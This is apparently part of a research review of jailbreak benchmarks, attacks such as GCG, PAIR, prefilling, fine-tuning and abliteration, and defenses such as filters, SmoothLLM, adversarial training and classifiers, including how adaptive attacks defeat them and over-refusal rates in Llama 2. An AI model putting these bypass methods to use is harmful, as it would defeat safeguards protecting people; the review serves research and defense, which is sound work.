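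The tests on GPT-5 had a similar problem. Lian and colleagues reached the model through a Microsoft service with its own content filter, to which they attribute many of the failures. They believe that GPT-5 had often started to comply before the filter blocked the reply. But according to the error message they reproduce, the prompt triggered the block, so it is hard to be sure that GPT-5 would have answered. Finding out would require running the model without the filter, which outsiders generally can't do.

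## How the choice of models shaped the attacks studied

When an attack on a closed model fails, outsiders often can't tell whether the model, a filter or a recent update stopped it. Researchers who wanted to compare attacks needed targets that stayed the same, and many chose Vicuna and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat, which became standard targets. Most of the attacks they tested on these models added text to a short harmful request and relied on a single reply.

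### How two models became standard targets

Zou and colleagues gave later researchers a complete experiment to copy. Their benchmark, AdvBench, contains about 500 harmful requests and 500 harmful strings, and they published results for GCG and three other attacks on Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat. Later researchers could test a new attack on the same requests and models and compare the results with GCG's. They could have used AdvBench with any chat model, since it is only a list of text.

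Many groups changed some part of the experiment. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, found at least nine different ways of evaluating attacks in ten papers, which rarely compared the same methods. They also found AdvBench less varied than its size suggests, with only 58 distinct requests once rewordings were removed. Their own benchmark, released in February 2024, had 510 requests, and they used it to compare 18 attacks on 33 models.

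Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, took a narrower approach that April, with 100 harmful requests and four models. (Patrick Chao had also led the work on PAIR.)

| Benchmark | Open-weight targets | Closed targets |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, July 2023 | Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat for direct attacks, several others for transfer | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude and PaLM 2, for transfer |
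| HarmBench, February 2024 | Llama 2-Chat, Vicuna, Baichuan 2, Qwen, Koala, Orca 2, SOLAR, Mistral, Mixtral, OpenChat, Starling and Zephyr, several in more than one size; three models that accept images; one that the benchmark's developers had trained to resist GCG | Two versions each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, three of Claude, Gemini Pro, and a GPT-4 that accepts images |
| JailbreakBench, April 2024 | Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-7B-Chat | One version each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |

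Mazeika and colleagues considered Llama 2-Chat a strong baseline for improving attacks because it resisted GCG better than any earlier model. They left out the March 2023 versions of OpenAI's models, which OpenAI had not promised to keep available past June 2024. They also warned that Anthropic and Google ran filters on their services that researchers couldn't turn off, so the results for Claude and Gemini did not measure the models alone.

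Chao and colleagues advised anyone submitting a new attack to include results on Vicuna and Llama 2 "for direct comparison with previous attacks." By then, the two models were useful targets largely because other researchers had already used them, and each new paper that followed the advice gave later researchers more reason to use them too.

The computing time attacks required also favored small models. In Mazeika and colleagues' experiments, GCG took about 20 minutes per request on a 7-billion-parameter model with a data-center GPU. At that rate, HarmBench's 400 text requests would take about 133 hours for one model. Mazeika and colleagues reported no direct GCG attacks on Mixtral or the 72-billion-parameter Qwen.

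The two standard targets, Vicuna and Llama 2, differ greatly in difficulty, which can make it hard to rank attacks of intermediate strength. When Chao and colleagues tested four attacks, all succeeded on between 69% and 90% of requests to Vicuna. On Llama 2, three of the four scored 3% or less, while the fourth, the random search by Andriushchenko and colleagues, scored 90%. A researcher whose attack was somewhat better than GCG might not have been able to show it on either model.

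### The same targets two years later

In *Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models using Exponentiated Gradient Descent* (May 2025), Biswas, Nishino and colleagues tested a new gradient attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Vicuna-7B and three other models with about 7 billion parameters. Like GBDA, the attack searches over token probabilities. They compared it with GCG on requests from AdvBench, HarmBench, JailbreakBench and a fourth collection, and ran everything on one GPU. They called the five models state-of-the-art, although Llama 2 was nearly two years old.

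The same five models appear in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models* (2025), an August paper on the same method. *Advancing Jailbreak Strategies* (2025) uses Vicuna-7B, Llama 2 and Llama 3, and justifies the choice by calling them "highly influential." *Jailbreaking with Universal Multi-Prompts* (2025) includes Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat alongside newer models from Meta, Mistral and Google.

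Researchers also kept testing attacks on old closed models. *Exploring Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs through Intent Concealment and Diversion* (2025) follows earlier papers in using GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two early Claude models and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat for its AdvBench experiments. It adds newer models, including Claude 3 and Llama 3.1, on a second set of requests. This seems a sensible compromise, since the old models allow comparison with earlier attacks and the new ones show whether the attack is still relevant.

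The 2023 models and the benchmarks built around them were still in use in 2026. Lian and colleagues used Vicuna as the surrogate for their best attack on GPT-5, and *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) recommends HarmBench as especially valuable for improving safety training. But these few examples can't show what share of papers relied on the old targets, or whether that share was rising or falling.

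### The case for fixed open targets

Two position papers from February 2025 criticized research on attacking language models, and both described closed models as part of the problem. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argued in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that the field had moved to problems harder to define, solve and evaluate than the earlier ones with images. They also pointed out that companies often update closed models without saying so. Two of the four authors, Carlini and Tramèr, had worked on both the image and the language-model problems.

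Schwinn and colleagues made the same complaint, noting that some closed models became resistant to GCG's suffixes soon after Zou and colleagues published them, for reasons outsiders couldn't determine. After Chao and colleagues released their JailbreakBench attack prompts, GCG's success rate on the GPT models dropped to about 5%, which they thought was probably due to safety patches.

Schwinn and colleagues wanted academics to concentrate on open models, including small ones. They argued that nobody had yet made even a 7-billion-parameter model robust, so researchers could work on an unsolved problem without the latest commercial model. Universities also lack the computing power to compete with companies on large-scale safety training. They thought academics could contribute more by testing basic ideas under controlled conditions and reporting reproducible results. They still wanted some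 academic work on closed models, and proposed that companies give researchers access to fixed versions for a guaranteed period.

They also suggested targets much simpler than Vicuna, such as a model trained to withhold a secret key unless the input contained a hidden trigger. An attack would succeed if it made the model reveal the key, so nobody would have to judge whether a reply was harmful. Because the developer would know that a working input existed, a failure would show that the attack had missed it. Carlini and colleagues' brute-force test on GPT-2 also used cases where a working input was known to exist.

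Schwinn and colleagues acknowledged several objections. Real attackers have to get past a whole product, which may filter inputs and outputs and track suspicious users. A researcher who studies only a bare model could miss weaknesses elsewhere in the system. A similar problem arose in image research, where some defenses that worked well against small pixel changes failed when an attacker altered the colors. Open models may also always lag behind closed ones, and a solution to a simplified problem could be out of date before anyone can use it.

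These objections matter more for some research than others. Rando and colleagues distinguish papers that expose real-world vulnerabilities from papers that try to advance scientific understanding, and they want authors to say which kind they are writing. Someone comparing two search algorithms can learn a lot from Llama 2, despite its age, because both algorithms face the same problem. The results are much weaker evidence about the safety of chat models now in use.

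### Different results on the same model

Fixed weights let researchers compare results across papers, but the comparison may not be fair. Zou and colleagues reported that GCG succeeded on 56% of requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat when it optimized a separate suffix for each. The figure was 34.5% in Mazeika and colleagues' tests on short requests and 3% in Chao and colleagues' tests.

Chao and colleagues attributed their lower results for GCG mainly to harder requests and a stricter judge. The requests probably don't explain much of the gap on Llama 2, because 18 of the 100 came from AdvBench and GCG succeeded on only one of those. If its true success rate had been near 56%, one success in 18 would have been extremely unlikely. The researchers may have picked unusually hard requests from AdvBench, but the requests would have to be very hard to explain so low a rate.

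The judge is a more likely cause. On a test set of 300 replies, the phrase-matching judge from the GCG paper wrongly classified 64.2% of the non-jailbreaks as jailbreaks. The Llama 3 judge that Chao and colleagues chose did so for 11.6%. Reply length can matter too. Mazeika and colleagues found that it could change a phrase-matching success rate by up to 30%, so they fixed the length at 512 tokens. JailbreakBench uses 150 by default.

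In JailbreakBench, Chao and colleagues also gave each model a system prompt, an instruction that it reads before the user's message. Llama 2's prompt was a long instruction to be safe and avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content, while Vicuna's only described an assistant that gives helpful, detailed and polite answers. Part of the difference between the two models' results may therefore come from the prompts rather than the weights. GCG's results can also vary greatly between runs, so some of the difference between the three papers' results may be due to chance.

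A researcher therefore can't safely compare a new attack with a GCG score copied from an earlier paper, even if both attacks target the same model. It is safer to rerun the old attack under the new conditions, as Biswas and colleagues did with their three baselines. This takes more work, but having the weights makes it possible.

### How well the standard targets represent other models

Mazeika and colleagues' results partly support the habit of testing small models. On short requests, GCG succeeded 34.5% of the time against the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat, 28.0% against the 13-billion and 36.0% against the 70-billion. They found no relationship between size and robustness across six model families, so a laboratory that can afford only the smallest version of a model can still learn something about the largest.

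Robustness varied greatly between model families, which the researchers took as a sign that training data and methods mattered much more than size. Vicuna and Llama 2-Chat can't represent this variety well because newer versions of Vicuna also start from Llama 2, so the two differ mainly in how their developers tuned them.

The choice of target model can also change which attack looks best. The table below shows some of Mazeika and colleagues' results on short requests. AutoDAN uses a genetic algorithm to improve handwritten jailbreaks. The shared GCG suffixes were optimized on two sizes each of Llama 2-Chat and Vicuna.

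| Attack | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Vicuna-7B | Zephyr-7B | GPT-4, June 2023 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 21.5% | 83.0% | 10.0% |
| GCG, separate suffixes | 34.5% | 90.0% | 90.5% | No weights |
| GCG, shared suffixes | 16.8% | 83.7% | 78.6% | 14.0% |
| AutoDAN | 0.5% | 89.5% | 97.5% | Not tested |
| PAIR | 7.5% | 65.5% | 70.0% | 38.5% |
| TAP | 5.5% | 67.3% | 83.0% | 43.7% |
| Handwritten jailbreaks | 0.1% | 47.5% | 83.4% | 3.9% |

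AutoDAN did as well as GCG on Vicuna but almost never worked on Llama 2, so a researcher who tested only Vicuna would conclude that the two attacks were equally good. Zephyr, which had little safety tuning, complied with 83.0% of harmful requests made without any attack, and PAIR did worse on it than asking directly.

The comparison between Llama 2 and GPT-4 matters more for anyone interested in commercial models. PAIR and TAP scored only 7.5% and 5.5% on Llama 2, but 38.5% and 43.7% on GPT-4. The shared GCG suffixes did better than both on Llama 2, yet on GPT-4 they scored only four percentage points more than plain requests. These results reflect access as well as search method, since PAIR and TAP could query GPT-4 while GCG had to rely on transfer, but a real attacker would face the same restriction. Researchers who dropped every attack that failed on Llama 2 would have dropped some of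 the better ones for GPT-4.

Llama 2-Chat is also unusually reluctant to answer. To check for excessive refusals, Chao and colleagues wrote 100 harmless requests on the same topics as their harmful ones. For example, they paired a request for help setting up a fake charity with one for examples of businesses that had misused donations. Llama 2 refused more than 60% of the harmless requests, compared with 9% for Vicuna. Some of these requests were borderline, and the system prompt may have made Llama 2 more cautious. Even so, few companies would want a product that refused so often. An attack may fail on Llama 2 because of a general reluctance that most commercial models don't share.

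### Short requests and single replies

Most requests in AdvBench and similar collections are short and self-contained. An attacker sends one message, the model replies once, and a judge decides whether the attack succeeded. HarmBench and JailbreakBench kept this basic format.

A single-turn attack suits GCG because there is only one message to optimize and one reply to aim for. A multi-turn conversation is harder to optimize because if the attacker changes the first message, the model may reply differently, and the attacker's next message may no longer make sense.

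Mazeika and colleagues departed from the short format by adding 100 requests with background material to their benchmark. In one, the model receives a voter's profile and has to write her a personal email containing a false claim about election fraud. They argued that such requests were more realistic and potentially more harmful because a search engine can't fulfill them. One of the researchers searched Google for answers to 20 randomly chosen requests from each of several collections. The searches found answers to half of the sampled AdvBench requests and none of those with background material. The difference is large, but the test was small and was run by one person who had helped create the benchmark.

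The models were generally easier to attack on these longer requests. GCG's success rate rose from 34.5% to 58.0% on the smallest Llama 2-Chat and from 36.0% to 68.0% on the largest. Without an attack, the smallest model complied with only 3.0% of the longer requests, so a greater willingness to comply can't explain its increase. Vicuna complied with 52.0% of them without an attack, up from 21.5%, although GCG's success rate on it fell from 90.0% to 80.0%. Tests that use only AdvBench may therefore make some models look safer than they are, particularly on requests where a model could do the most harm.

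Attacks over several turns are a larger omission. Rando and colleagues list them, along with role play and social engineering, among the successful attacks that exploit qualities automated methods can't easily optimize. They cite evidence that people still find stronger attacks by hand than automated methods do. On images, by contrast, automated attacks consistently beat manual ones. Schwinn and colleagues add that simple rewordings discovered by people rather than algorithms, such as putting a request in the past tense, jailbroke most leading models.

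In November 2025, Cisco reported tests of eight open-weight models with single-turn and multi-turn attacks. The multi-turn attacks succeeded between about 26% and 93% of the time, depending on the model, or two to ten times as often as the single-turn attacks. Cisco sells AI security products, and part of the gap may exist because an attacker with several turns has more chances to succeed. But a gap this large suggests that a low success rate for single-turn attacks is a poor predictor of how a model will behave in a longer conversation.

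Vicuna and Llama 2 can both hold a conversation, so researchers could have run multi-turn attacks on them from the start. The benchmarks and search methods did more than the choice of models to keep attention on single messages.

The models themselves limited research on attacks against agents. An agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to read web pages or send email. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material the agent will read, to try to make it take an action its user didn't authorize. The attacker doesn't need to make the model write anything harmful, and researchers can often measure success by checking whether the agent took the action, such as sending an email. AdvBench doesn't test for such attacks, because its prompts request harmful text.

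A model has to be fairly good at using tools before it makes sense to study how an attacker might misdirect it. Rando and colleagues wrote that few open models were effective enough at this to support reproducible research. They cited a 2024 benchmark, so the shortage may since have eased. They also described obstacles that open weights alone would not remove. Building a realistic environment for an agent takes a lot of resources, and many researchers simulate one and let another language model judge the outcome. The agent may call its tools several times, and researchers often can't see the intermediate steps, which makes an attack hard to improve. Most attacks on agents therefore used instructions written by hand, and these often worked.

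### Attacks that require the weights

JailbreakBench, a standard test, prohibits attackers from changing the system prompt or writing the start of the model's reply. These limits make sense for comparing text attacks, but anyone who runs a chat model on their own computer can ignore them.

The owner can also skip text and feed the model embeddings that don't belong to any token, as the 2024 attack by Schwinn and others does. According to Biswas and colleagues, this attack uses gradient descent to adjust the embeddings at every position at once, whereas GCG changes one token at a time.

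An embedding attack doesn't produce text, so the attacker can't paste it into ChatGPT or try it on another model. To compare the method with GCG, Biswas and colleagues had to replace each embedding with the nearest real token, which can ruin the attack. Schwinn and colleagues (2025) accept that attacks on a model's internal values may seem unrealistic because they require the weights, and say such attacks are mostly useful during development. For example, the attacks can give researchers a quicker estimate of how a model might fail in the worst case. But the required access is realistic for an open-weight model, because attackers can download the weights.

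Fine-tuning is a simpler option for someone who wants harmful answers. In 2023, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish used it to largely remove the refusals from Llama 2-Chat, including its 70-billion-parameter version, despite Meta's extensive safety training. They used one GPU and had a budget of less than $200.

An attack like this would have made little sense in image research. As Rando and colleagues point out, someone who could retrain a classifier could simply make it inaccurate, and nobody would learn anything from that. A chat model contains knowledge the attacker wants, and it can still be useful after its refusals are removed. The attacker also doesn't have to preserve all of the model's other abilities. Rando and colleagues mention pruning, which deletes some of a network's weights, as another attack that takes advantage of this.

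A person with the weights of Llama 2-Chat can fine-tune it to answer harmful requests without a special suffix, so they have little practical reason to spend 20 minutes per request running GCG. The text attacks that researchers developed on open models are a greater practical threat to closed models, whose users can only send messages.

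## Which defenses could be built and tested

A company that offers a chat model as a service can put a wrapper around it that screens each message before the model reads it and each reply before the user sees it. Outside researchers can do the same with any model they can query, even without its weights. Making the model itself harder to jailbreak requires changing its weights, so outside researchers could try that only on open models. Researchers also developed the first wrappers on open models, because they needed attacks to test them against, and GCG requires gradients to generate attacks.

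### Filtering and rewriting prompts

In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) adapted three ideas from image research to chat models: detecting attacks, cleaning up inputs, and training on attacks. They mainly used 20-token GCG suffixes optimized on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna and Guanaco.

GCG suffixes are usually gibberish, and a language model assigns gibberish a low probability. The detector measures this with perplexity:

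$$\log \mathrm{PPL}(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Here $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the tokens of the prompt. If a model gave every token in a sentence a probability of 1 in 20, the sentence's perplexity would be 20. A string of unrelated tokens might have a perplexity in the thousands. Jain and colleagues rejected any prompt whose perplexity was higher than that of every request in AdvBench. A second version of the filter checked ten tokens at a time, so that a long, ordinary request couldn't mask a strange suffix by lowering the average.

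Without a filter, the suffixes succeeded on 79% of requests to Vicuna and 96% of those to Guanaco. On each of five open models, at most 1% of the attacks got past the filter. But the basic version also rejected an average of 6% of ordinary instructions, and the ten-token version rejected 9%. On Vicuna, they rejected 11% and 15%. Jain and colleagues considered it untenable to discard one in ten harmless prompts, and suggested sending flagged prompts to other checks instead. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, a review from April 2024, calls perplexity filters appealing because they have few false positives. These measurements don't support that claim, although a higher threshold would have flagged fewer ordinary prompts and might still have caught most suffixes.

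An attacker who knows about the filter can search for a suffix that also has low perplexity. Jain and colleagues tried this by adding perplexity to the loss that GCG minimizes. Nearly all the resulting attacks could get past the basic filter. Only 20% got past the stricter ten-token version, and at that point the suffixes were about as effective as no attack. Shorter suffixes did better. Suffixes of ten tokens succeeded 52% of the time and passed the stricter filter 32% of the time, so at most 32% could have done both. The researchers would have expected an optimizer to meet both goals easily on images. They attributed the difference to weak text search methods, which they said might or might not improve rapidly.

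The perplexity filter also looked strong because Jain and colleagues tested it mainly on an attack that produces strange text. The filter detects such text whether or not the request is harmful. Many handwritten jailbreaks were already in ordinary English, and PAIR, which came out a month later, also writes readable prompts. If they had tested it mainly on readable prompts, the filter would probably have seemed almost useless.

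They also tried having ChatGPT paraphrase each prompt before the target model saw it. A paraphrase keeps the meaning of a normal request but usually drops a meaningless suffix. On Vicuna, this cut the attack's success rate from 79% to 5%, the same as with no attack. On Guanaco, the rate fell from 96% to 33%, close to the 31% without an attack. Paraphrasing could not help much on Alpaca, which complied with 95% of harmful requests even without an attack. The quality of ordinary replies dropped by about 10%, partly because ChatGPT sometimes answered an instruction instead of rewording it.

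An attacker could get around this defense by finding a prompt that makes the paraphraser write out the adversarial suffix. Jain and colleagues used GCG to find an input that made Llama-2-7B-Chat, acting as the paraphraser, reproduce a ten-token adversarial string exactly. They had Llama 2's weights, however, and expected the attack to be harder against a secret paraphraser.

A milder way to clean up inputs was to break tokens into smaller pieces, such as "studying" into "study" and "ing." The text stays the same, but the model no longer receives the exact tokens that GCG chose. This lowered the attack's success rate on Vicuna from 79% to 52%, but it raised Vicuna's compliance with harmful requests that contained no attack from 6% to 11%, perhaps because the model had learned to refuse requests only when they were tokenized in the usual way.

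### Voting over altered copies

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) exploits another weakness of GCG. Randomly changing 10% of the characters in suffixes that worked on Vicuna or Llama 2 could reduce their success rate to below 1%. The defense makes several copies of the whole prompt, changes random characters in each, and runs the model on all of them. A judge classifies each reply as a jailbreak or not, and SmoothLLM returns a reply from the majority group.

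If each altered copy has a probability $\alpha$ of not jailbreaking the model, the chance that the defense works with $N$ copies is

$$\mathrm{DSP} = \sum_{t=\lceil N/2 \rceil}^{N} \binom{N}{t}\, \alpha^t (1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

Voting over several randomly changed copies of a prompt makes the defense more reliable against attacks that the changes usually break, but less reliable against attacks that usually survive them. Suppose the changes break a GCG suffix in 80% of copies. A single copy would stop the attack 80% of the time, and a vote over ten copies would stop it 99.4% of the time. If a readable jailbreak still works after a few typos, so that the changes break only 20% of copies, a single copy would stop it 20% of the time and the vote would stop it only about 3% of the time.

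Robey and colleagues also derived a formula for $\alpha$, which lets them guarantee a level of protection. The guarantee assumes that an attack always fails once a certain number of characters in its suffix have changed. That is roughly true of GCG suffixes, but there is no reason to expect it of a jailbreak that relies on a persuasive story.

*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, a paper from February 2024, says that such character changes provide only "moderate robustness" against attacks like PAIR, with an unfavorable trade-off in normal performance. It proposes rewording prompts while preserving their meaning. Robey later told Penn Engineering, in *AI can write a wedding toast or summarize a paper*, that attacks based on social engineering were a notable concern. An early abstract of *SmoothLLM* says that the method reduces attack success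 "to below one percentage point" on numerous popular models. The abstract of the later version, which Robey and colleagues published in 2025, claims only "improved robustness" against four named attacks.

Researchers still test new attacks against both wrappers. *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* (August 2026) uses a perplexity filter and a six-copy version of SmoothLLM. The filter computes perplexity with GPT-2 because proprietary services don't supply the token probabilities it needs. Getting past these two defenses shows that an attack's prompts are neither gibberish nor easily broken by small changes, but the defenses date from 2023 and are no longer a demanding test.

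### Training the model against attacks

Adversarial training, in which developers attack a model during training and teach it to withstand the attacks, had been the most successful defense for image classifiers, but it takes far more computation for chat models. Attacking an image may take only a few gradient steps, while Jain and colleagues noted that generating a single GCG suffix could take hours. They trained on human-written harmful prompts instead, and their models still complied with 95% or 96% of requests under attack. A harsher version of the training made the model repeat the same word in reply to almost everything.

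Mazeika and colleagues found a way to include GCG in training that takes less compute. Their method, R2D2, keeps a pool of 180 unfinished attacks. At each training step, it picks eight of these and runs GCG on them for five more rounds against the current model. It then adjusts the weights to make the model less likely to agree and more likely to give a fixed refusal. Each step also includes ordinary conversations to keep the model useful. New attacks periodically replace some of the old ones.

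The method saves time because it never starts eight new searches at once. At 20 minutes per attack, finding eight from scratch at each of the 500 training steps would take about 1,300 GPU-hours. R2D2's whole training took 16 hours on eight GPUs, or 128 GPU-hours. Mazeika and colleagues started from the base version of Mistral 7B and used much of Zephyr's training setup, so Zephyr shows roughly how the model would behave without the defense.

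| Attack | Zephyr, short requests | R2D2, short requests | Zephyr, requests with background | R2D2, requests with background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 1.0% | 86.0% | 48.0% |
| GCG, separate suffixes | 90.5% | 0.0% | 90.0% | 21.0% |
| Handwritten jailbreaks | 83.4% | 5.2% | 88.7% | 36.2% |
| AutoDAN | 97.5% | 10.5% | 96.0% | 43.0% |
| PAIR | 70.0% | 57.5% | 85.0% | 67.0% |
| TAP | 83.0% | 76.5% | 91.0% | 78.0% |

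GCG never succeeded on a short request to R2D2. Across all the text requests, it succeeded 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% on the smallest Llama 2-Chat. But TAP succeeded on 76.5% of short requests to R2D2, compared with 5.5% for Llama 2. A researcher who tested only GCG would have missed this weakness and ranked R2D2 well above Llama 2.

Mazeika and colleagues considered R2D2 broadly robust because the average success rate of attacks against it was the third lowest among the models they tested. They acknowledged that it improved less against attacks unlike GCG and suggested training on a wider variety of attacks. But the average success rate can be misleading, because several of the attacks resemble GCG and a real attacker needs only the one that works best.

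R2D2 complied with 48.0% of requests that included background material when the researchers simply asked, but only 21.0% when they used GCG. The attack seems to have made refusals more likely. One plausible explanation is that R2D2 had learned to refuse prompts with odd suffixes more than it had learned to recognize harmful requests. The training did relatively little harm to its ordinary conversation. It scored 6.0 on a standard test, compared with 6.5 for Mistral's own chat model.

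Xhonneux and others proposed a faster kind of adversarial training in 2024. It attacks the embeddings directly, which produces training examples without a slow search for tokens. They tested the method on small open models, including Gemma, Mistral and Llama 2, and found that it also improved resistance to text attacks such as GCG and PAIR.

The same year, Andy Zou, who had also led the work on GCG, and others introduced circuit breakers, which act on the model's internal activations. Training changes the activations that accompany harmful output, so that the reply breaks down if the model starts to write something harmful. In principle, this should work regardless of the prompt. Zou and the others tested circuit breakers on open models from Mistral and Meta and reported that they worked against a range of attacks not used in training.

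### Twelve defenses under stronger attack

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues retested circuit breakers and 11 other defenses in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues thought those tests were too easy, because they used either fixed lists of old attacks or standard algorithms, such as GCG, that weren't adapted to the defense.

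One test of circuit breakers used reinforcement learning to train a language model as the attacker. In each session, the attacker had five tries at writing a prompt, and after each try it received the target's reply and a score to use in revising the prompt. After a batch of sessions, training adjusted the attacker's weights to make high-scoring prompts more likely. The score used the probability of a harmful reply, so the attack needed the target's token probabilities but not its gradients.

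Only circuit breakers and RPO are defenses against jailbreaks. The other ten defend against prompt injection.

| Defense | How it works | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | Changes activations linked to harmful output | 100% |
| RPO | Adds an optimized protective text to the prompt | 98% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | 96% |
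| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted part of the input | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Screen inputs with a separate detector | Above 90% each |
| PIGuard | Screens inputs with a separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether an input distracts a model from repeating a secret | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
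| MELON | Repeats the run without the user's request and compares the actions | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defense |

These figures come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the defenses, but they do show that the earlier tests were unreliable. Against MetaSecAlign, for example, a fixed set of attacks succeeded 2% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time.

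The researchers used a gradient attack, GCG, only against RPO, and it succeeded 96% of the time. They generally recommended working directly with text because they considered gradient attacks on language models unreliable. This was a change for Carlini and Tramèr, two of the paper's 14 authors, who had spent years breaking image defenses with gradients.

Jain and colleagues argued in 2023 that the attacker's computing budget should count when judging a defense. They estimated that GCG already needed five to six orders of magnitude more computation than an attack on an image classifier, so a defense that increased this further could be valuable. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers a large budget because they thought a defense that fails after a day on a GPU cluster should not count as secure. How much the budget matters depends partly on what the attacker is looking for.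 Having to run a large search for each request would put off many people, but someone who finds a reusable jailbreak has to search only once and can then share it. Nasr and colleagues accepted that detectors were still useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

They also ran a prompt injection contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Together, the participants broke every scenario in a subset where the automated search broke 69%. Most individual attempts failed. In one scenario, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning turned on, and 0.4% succeeded when MELON protected it. So MELON may have stopped most attempts, even though it could not stop a large group of determined attackers.

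The contest's attack success rates are a rough guide at best. With PromptGuard in place, the rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. A filter is unlikely to make a model easier to attack, so the difference probably reflects who took part and how hard they tried.

### Safeguards for open weights

All these defenses assume that the attacker can only send the model text. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can skip the wrapper and change the weights.

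In 2024, Arditi and others showed that refusal in 13 open chat models depended largely on a single direction in the activations. At each layer, a model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The researchers ran harmful and harmless requests through a model, averaged the points for each group, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one to get the direction from harmless requests toward harmful ones. When they removed this component from the activations, the model mostly stopped refusing, and when they added it, the model refused even harmless requests.

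The researchers needed open weights for this discovery, both to read the activations and to alter them while the model ran. The finding also fits Kolter's description of refusal training as plastered over the model's existing knowledge, because that knowledge remained after they removed the direction.

An attacker can permanently remove the refusal direction by editing the weights, a method called abliteration. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested abliteration on models hardened against a different threat, fine-tuning.

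One of these safeguards, TAR, simulates the attack during training. It copies the model, fine-tunes the copy on harmful examples for a few steps, and measures how harmful the copy is. It then adjusts the original weights so that a copy attacked this way would still tend to refuse.

The other, SEAM, aims to make fine-tuning backfire. Its training lowers the similarity between two gradients:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SD}} = \mathrm{sim}\left(\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\text{harmful}),\ \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\text{harmless})\right)$$

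The first gradient shows how the weights $\theta$ affect the loss on harmful answers, and the second shows how they affect the loss on harmless ones. If the two point in opposite directions, each fine-tuning step that makes the model better at harmful answers makes it worse at harmless ones, so the attacker ends up with a model that complies with harmful requests but is not much use.

In their main tests, Kuo and colleagues used abliteration and prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first few words of the model's reply. They didn't fine-tune the models in these tests. The table gives their results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on three sets of harmful requests.

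| Requests | Safeguard | No attack | Prefilling | Abliteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | None | 13% | 20% | 85% |
| | SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% |
| | TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% |
| AdvBench | None | 5% | 10% | 97% |
| | SEAM | 0% | 7% | 96% |
| | TAR | 4% | 13% | 62% |
| HarmBench | None | 7% | 11% | 97% |
| | SEAM | 1% | 10% | 93% |
| | TAR | 29% | 27% | 33% |

As expected, SEAM gave almost no protection against abliteration on AdvBench and HarmBench, because it is designed to disrupt an attacker's fine-tuning and abliteration involves none. The test favored the attack, since the researchers tried 96 variants and counted a request as a success if any of them worked. But abliteration still succeeded between 70% and 96% of the time when they used only ten variants, chosen in advance using separate requests.

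TAR appears to have held up better, but the paper's figures for it are inconsistent. For the same full search on HarmBench, the success rate is 33% in one table and 77% in another. On BeaverTails, it is 26% in the main results and 83% in a later experiment. TAR also lowered the model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 68.0% to 47.4%, while SEAM lowered it to 63.0%. Some of TAR's apparent resistance may therefore come from the model being less capable.

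Kuo and colleagues then trained models to withstand abliteration by simulating it during training, much as TAR simulates fine-tuning. On BeaverTails, this cut abliteration's success rate from 99% to 65% but left fine-tuning's at about 77%. When the new method was combined with TAR, fine-tuning succeeded 43% of the time and abliteration 67%. On a small Gemma model, the new training raised the share of harmless requests refused from 0% to 11%.

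R2D2 had failed in a similar way, doing well against the attack used in its training but much worse against others. Open-weight safeguards are even harder to make robust because the attacker can combine any number of edits to the model. Kuo and colleagues concluded that a robust safeguard would have to remove the harmful knowledge itself, because knowledge that is only suppressed can be recovered. Their experiments support the claim about suppression, but they did not test whether developers can remove harmful knowledge without also losing useful knowledge.

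### What closed developers deploy

Users can't abliterate a closed model. Its developer can also control and monitor how people use it, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out.

Companies typically combine several safeguards. They train the model to refuse, screen prompts and replies with classifiers, watch for patterns of misuse, and suspend accounts. According to Mazeika and colleagues, filtering is the most widely used defense in commercial products. They also cite a way around it, in which a jailbroken model encodes its answer so that the output filter can't read it.

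Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic described in early 2025, is an unusually well-documented system of this kind. The company wrote rules about which content to allow and which to block, used language models to generate many examples from the rules, and trained classifiers on those examples. One classifier screens the prompt and another checks the reply as the model writes it. In Anthropic's own test on 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts, 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them.

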